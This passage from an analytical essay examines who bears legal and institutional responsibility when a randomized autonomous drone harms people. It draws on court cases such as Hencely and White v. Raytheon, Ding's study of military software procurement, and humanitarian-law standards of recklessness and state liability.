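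The Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely* has made the finding matter again. In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company, carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured while confronting him, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. A lower court ruled that such suits can't proceed when they arise from combat. In April 2026 the Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3, ruling that any federal interest in protecting combat decisions blocks a claim only if the challenged conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own.

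The majority doesn't mention *Koohi*, and Fluor was providing services rather than selling a weapon, so lower courts will have to work out what the ruling means for manufacturers. *Bentzlin* looks hard to defend now, because no officer decided to put a bad part in the missile. The result in *Koohi* may still hold where the real complaint is about a captain's decision to fire. For the drone, approving the distribution was plainly a military decision, but nobody in the military decided that the code should contain an error.

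Justice Alito, dissenting, warned that the trial would put military judgments before a jury, because Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting the bomber work on the base. A drone maker would have the same incentive to blame the officials who set the probabilities. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors were expected to reconsider their prices and approach to risk.

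### The suit against Raytheon

A strong claim can still end before a jury hears any evidence. The widow of Lieutenant Nathan White, the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, sued Raytheon, alleging that a malfunction had made the system mistake his jet for an enemy missile and that the company had already known about such errors.

Raytheon's answer is the closest real counterpart to the defence of an approved draw, because it implied that the Army had accepted a certain rate of misidentification. According to the trial judge's order, *White v. Raytheon Company* (Stearns, 2008), the company argued that the Army had set acceptable limits on how well Patriot identified targets, knew about those limits, and sent it to war anyway. Raytheon also blamed the way the military used the system, alleging among other things that the tactical director hadn't properly checked the target's data,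 that nobody had ordered the missile to destroy itself in flight, and that an early-warning aircraft was correctly tracking White as friendly but had no link to Patriot.

No court tested any of this. The secretary of the Army invoked the state secrets privilege over Patriot's identification software and rules of engagement. The privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Judge Stearns accepted that the widow could make an initial case from public information, but he saw no way for Raytheon to defend itself fairly without the secrets, and he dismissed the suit in December 2008. An appeals court had ended a similar case in 1991, over a missile-defence system that allegedly failed to protect a Navy frigate. In that case, Judge Winter held that the secrets prevented the plaintiff from making even an initial case.

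*Hencely* does not change this privilege, which would fit a randomized weapon especially well because the company's best evidence would be the approved distribution, and a government would want to hide that from enemies. If the government withheld it, a judge might follow Stearns and dismiss the suit because the company couldn't defend itself. The company would then win without proving that officials had approved anything or that the drone had drawn fairly.

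### What testers can be blamed for

It is unfair to blame testers for missing a risk that no practical test could have revealed. Confirming a risk as low as one harm in 10,000 sorties would take years of flights. Testers are still easy to blame because they handled the weapon before it killed anyone.

Testers can still be at fault for what they reported. If they reported after only 1,000 harmless flights that the drone met the approved risk, they misled the officials who relied on the report, because 1,000 flights are too few to show that. Testers did their job if they said plainly that they had never flown the drone at night and that no feasible test program could confirm the approved figure. An official who reads that and still signs off has accepted both the risk and the uncertainty about it.

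Investigators can also fairly blame testers for skipping a quick test that would have caught the fault. Rerunning the recorded alarm with new random seeds takes minutes and would expose the two-alarm coding error. A short series of test flights can also catch a defect that often causes harm. Even then, investigators should check who set the budget and the deadline, because testers don't usually choose either.

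In several well-known cases the testers found the problem. Patriot had misclassified targets in tests before 2003. Ding quotes government auditors on an earlier stage of Patriot's development, when the Army believed it had to go ahead with production although "test results identified major problems".

Ding (2024) argues that military software accidents often begin with how armed forces buy software. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials and contractors set the requirements first, then design, build and test the system. Operators get their main chance to comment near the end. By then, Ding argues, confusing displays are built in, developers have missed some of the ways crews will actually use the system, and known hazards have become too expensive to fix. Ding cites research on military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage, long before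 testers or commanders are involved.

In one of the study's cases, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, and ten sailors died. The ship's navigation software was in a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering, and the crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The Navy initially blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers. The NTSB concluded that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the operators' errors more likely. When the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding reports that nobody responsible for developing the software was held accountable.

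Ding also counted names in the Department of Defense's 153-page report on the Vincennes. The report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. This count is crude, since a report can criticize a display without naming its maker, but it fits the pattern in the McCain case.

As a contrast, Ding describes the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. An Air Force unit called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overwhelmed it, the team made several fixes within 12 hours. But a fault in that software might have sent an aircraft up without a tanker to refuel it, which is a different danger from shooting the wrong target. All four of Ding's cases are American and three are accidents, so they can't show how often the waterfall process produces safe software. The study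 makes a good case for investigating how a weapon was bought as well as the last few minutes before it did harm, but it is weaker evidence that a different process would have prevented these deaths.

The finding that "the draw was fair" could end an inquiry into the burnt truck, just as "Aegis worked as designed" nearly ended another. Investigators following Ding's approach would find out who wrote the list of probabilities and whether anyone who drove the convoys saw it before officials approved it.

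### Commanders and the risk they knew about

International humanitarian law, which governs how states fight, mainly protects civilians and others who aren't fighting. It hardly covers two soldiers killed by their own side, but it matters for the villager harmed by the drone that flies route B 30% of the time.

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 report by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts unintended harm by what the weapon's user foresaw. A user who foresaw the danger and took an unjustifiable risk was reckless. One who should have foreseen it but didn't was negligent. If the weapon's behavior was unforeseeable, no individual is criminally responsible.

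An unlucky draw is foreseeable, because somebody wrote down its probability. The approval file that helps the manufacturer therefore works against the officials and the commander, who can't say they didn't know and have to argue that the risk was justified. They have a much better excuse if the cause was a malfunction or a new kind of spoofing, unless someone had warned them about it.

The law is unsettled on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an unlawful attack is a war crime if someone carries it out "wilfully", and international tribunals have read this to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which many scholars think excludes recklessness. The United States has joined neither treaty. Some countries punish certain war crimes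 committed through negligence, while others treat carelessness as a matter for military discipline.

Officials higher in the chain of command can also be more certain that harm will occur. A commander who launches the two-route drone once accepts a 2.2% chance of harming a bystander. The officials who approve 500 such flights should expect about eleven harms, and the chance of none is about one in 68,000. They are therefore almost certain that someone will be harmed, and criminal law often treats near-certainty much like intent. That alone doesn't make them criminals, because the law accepts some incidental harm to civilians if it isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers also usually assess each attack separately. But if the accepted harm was excessive, the officials could foresee it more clearly than the commander could.

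Bo and colleagues write that users may assume a weapon's developers and testers acted in good faith, so commanders can usually rely on their work. But using the weapon outside the circumstances that its legal review and manual allow can be evidence of what the user knew or intended. A commander who kept the road on the drone's list after the convoys began travelling at night would have the same difficulty before a disciplinary board.

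### Does the state have to answer for an accident?

States disagree about legal responsibility for accidents. Bo and colleagues report the US view that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland holds that a state remains legally responsible for unlawful acts by its autonomous weapons, including those due to malfunctions. The two countries could therefore reach opposite conclusions if investigators find that a chip failed.

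Many lawyers also think that a state doesn't break the law through an honest and reasonable mistake, such as mistaking a bus for an armored vehicle after careful checks. An unlucky draw isn't a mistake in this sense, because nobody believed anything false. The drone took an approved route with a known risk, so the state has to defend that choice by showing that the expected harm wasn't excessive and that it had taken feasible precautions. The state therefore loses one of its easier defenses when a finding of an unlucky draw clears the manufacturer.

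States can also pay without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on the airliner, but accepted no legal liability.

Human Rights Watch thinks no finding would do much good. In a 2015 report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, it argued that commanders, programmers and manufacturers would nearly all escape criminal and civil liability for what fully autonomous weapons do, and it called for a ban. *Hencely* slightly weakens the claim about manufacturers, at least where investigators can show that the company departed from its instructions. Bo and colleagues are more hopeful that existing law can work if states clarify who must do what at each stage of a weapon's life.

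Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, wants states to pay whether or not anyone is to blame. In 2016 Crootof proposed a category of "war torts", under which a state would be strictly liable for serious violations of humanitarian law by its autonomous weapons. That would cover many malfunctions, but an unlucky draw with a lawful level of risk might not count as a violation. In 2022 Crootof widened the idea to lawful acts that harm civilians. The villager's family would then be paid without having to show whether the drone's draw was fair. The government would still need the finding to decide whether to ground the fleet or recover its money from the manufacturer. No state has adopted the proposal.

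### Who wants which finding

The manufacturer has the clearest interest in the finding. If investigators find a coding error, the company must repair every drone and may face a lawsuit, while an unlucky draw costs it almost nothing. Since *Hencely*, that financial difference may be much larger.

In principle, an unlucky draw puts blame on the officials who approved the distribution, but it may still suit them, because they are unlikely to be sued, they can say they accepted the risk properly, and the drones keep flying. A specification flaw is worse for them because it would mean they should never have accepted the risk. Testers have reason to favor any cause that no test could have caught. A commander would prefer a finding of malfunction to a finding that nobody passed on a convoy schedule. The families also have a stake in the finding, since they may need a defect to have any claim at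 all.

This makes "unlucky draw" the finding that insiders are least likely to challenge. Ding observes that military officers usually staff boards of inquiry and tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. Bo and colleagues cite critics who say that internal investigations often treat incidents separately and so miss systematic problems. If a shared coding error is repeatedly recorded as bad luck, only someone who compares the incidents will notice it.

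Taking such inquiries away from the organizations they might embarrass has a good precedent. In 1974 Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, whose rules and agencies the board often had to criticize. The McCain case suggests what an outside body can add, since the NTSB examined the ship's controls as well as the crew's actions. But the Navy's own review, published in October 2017, had already criticized designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators, so insiders can also find design faults.

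Outside investigators need security clearances and time to learn how the weapon works. A commander can't wait a year to decide whether to fly the next day, so the military will always need a quick inquiry of its own. An independent investigation matters most for distinguishing an unlucky draw from a specification flaw, because that depends on whether the approved risk was reasonable, and nobody who approved the one-in-ten figure should vote on that question.
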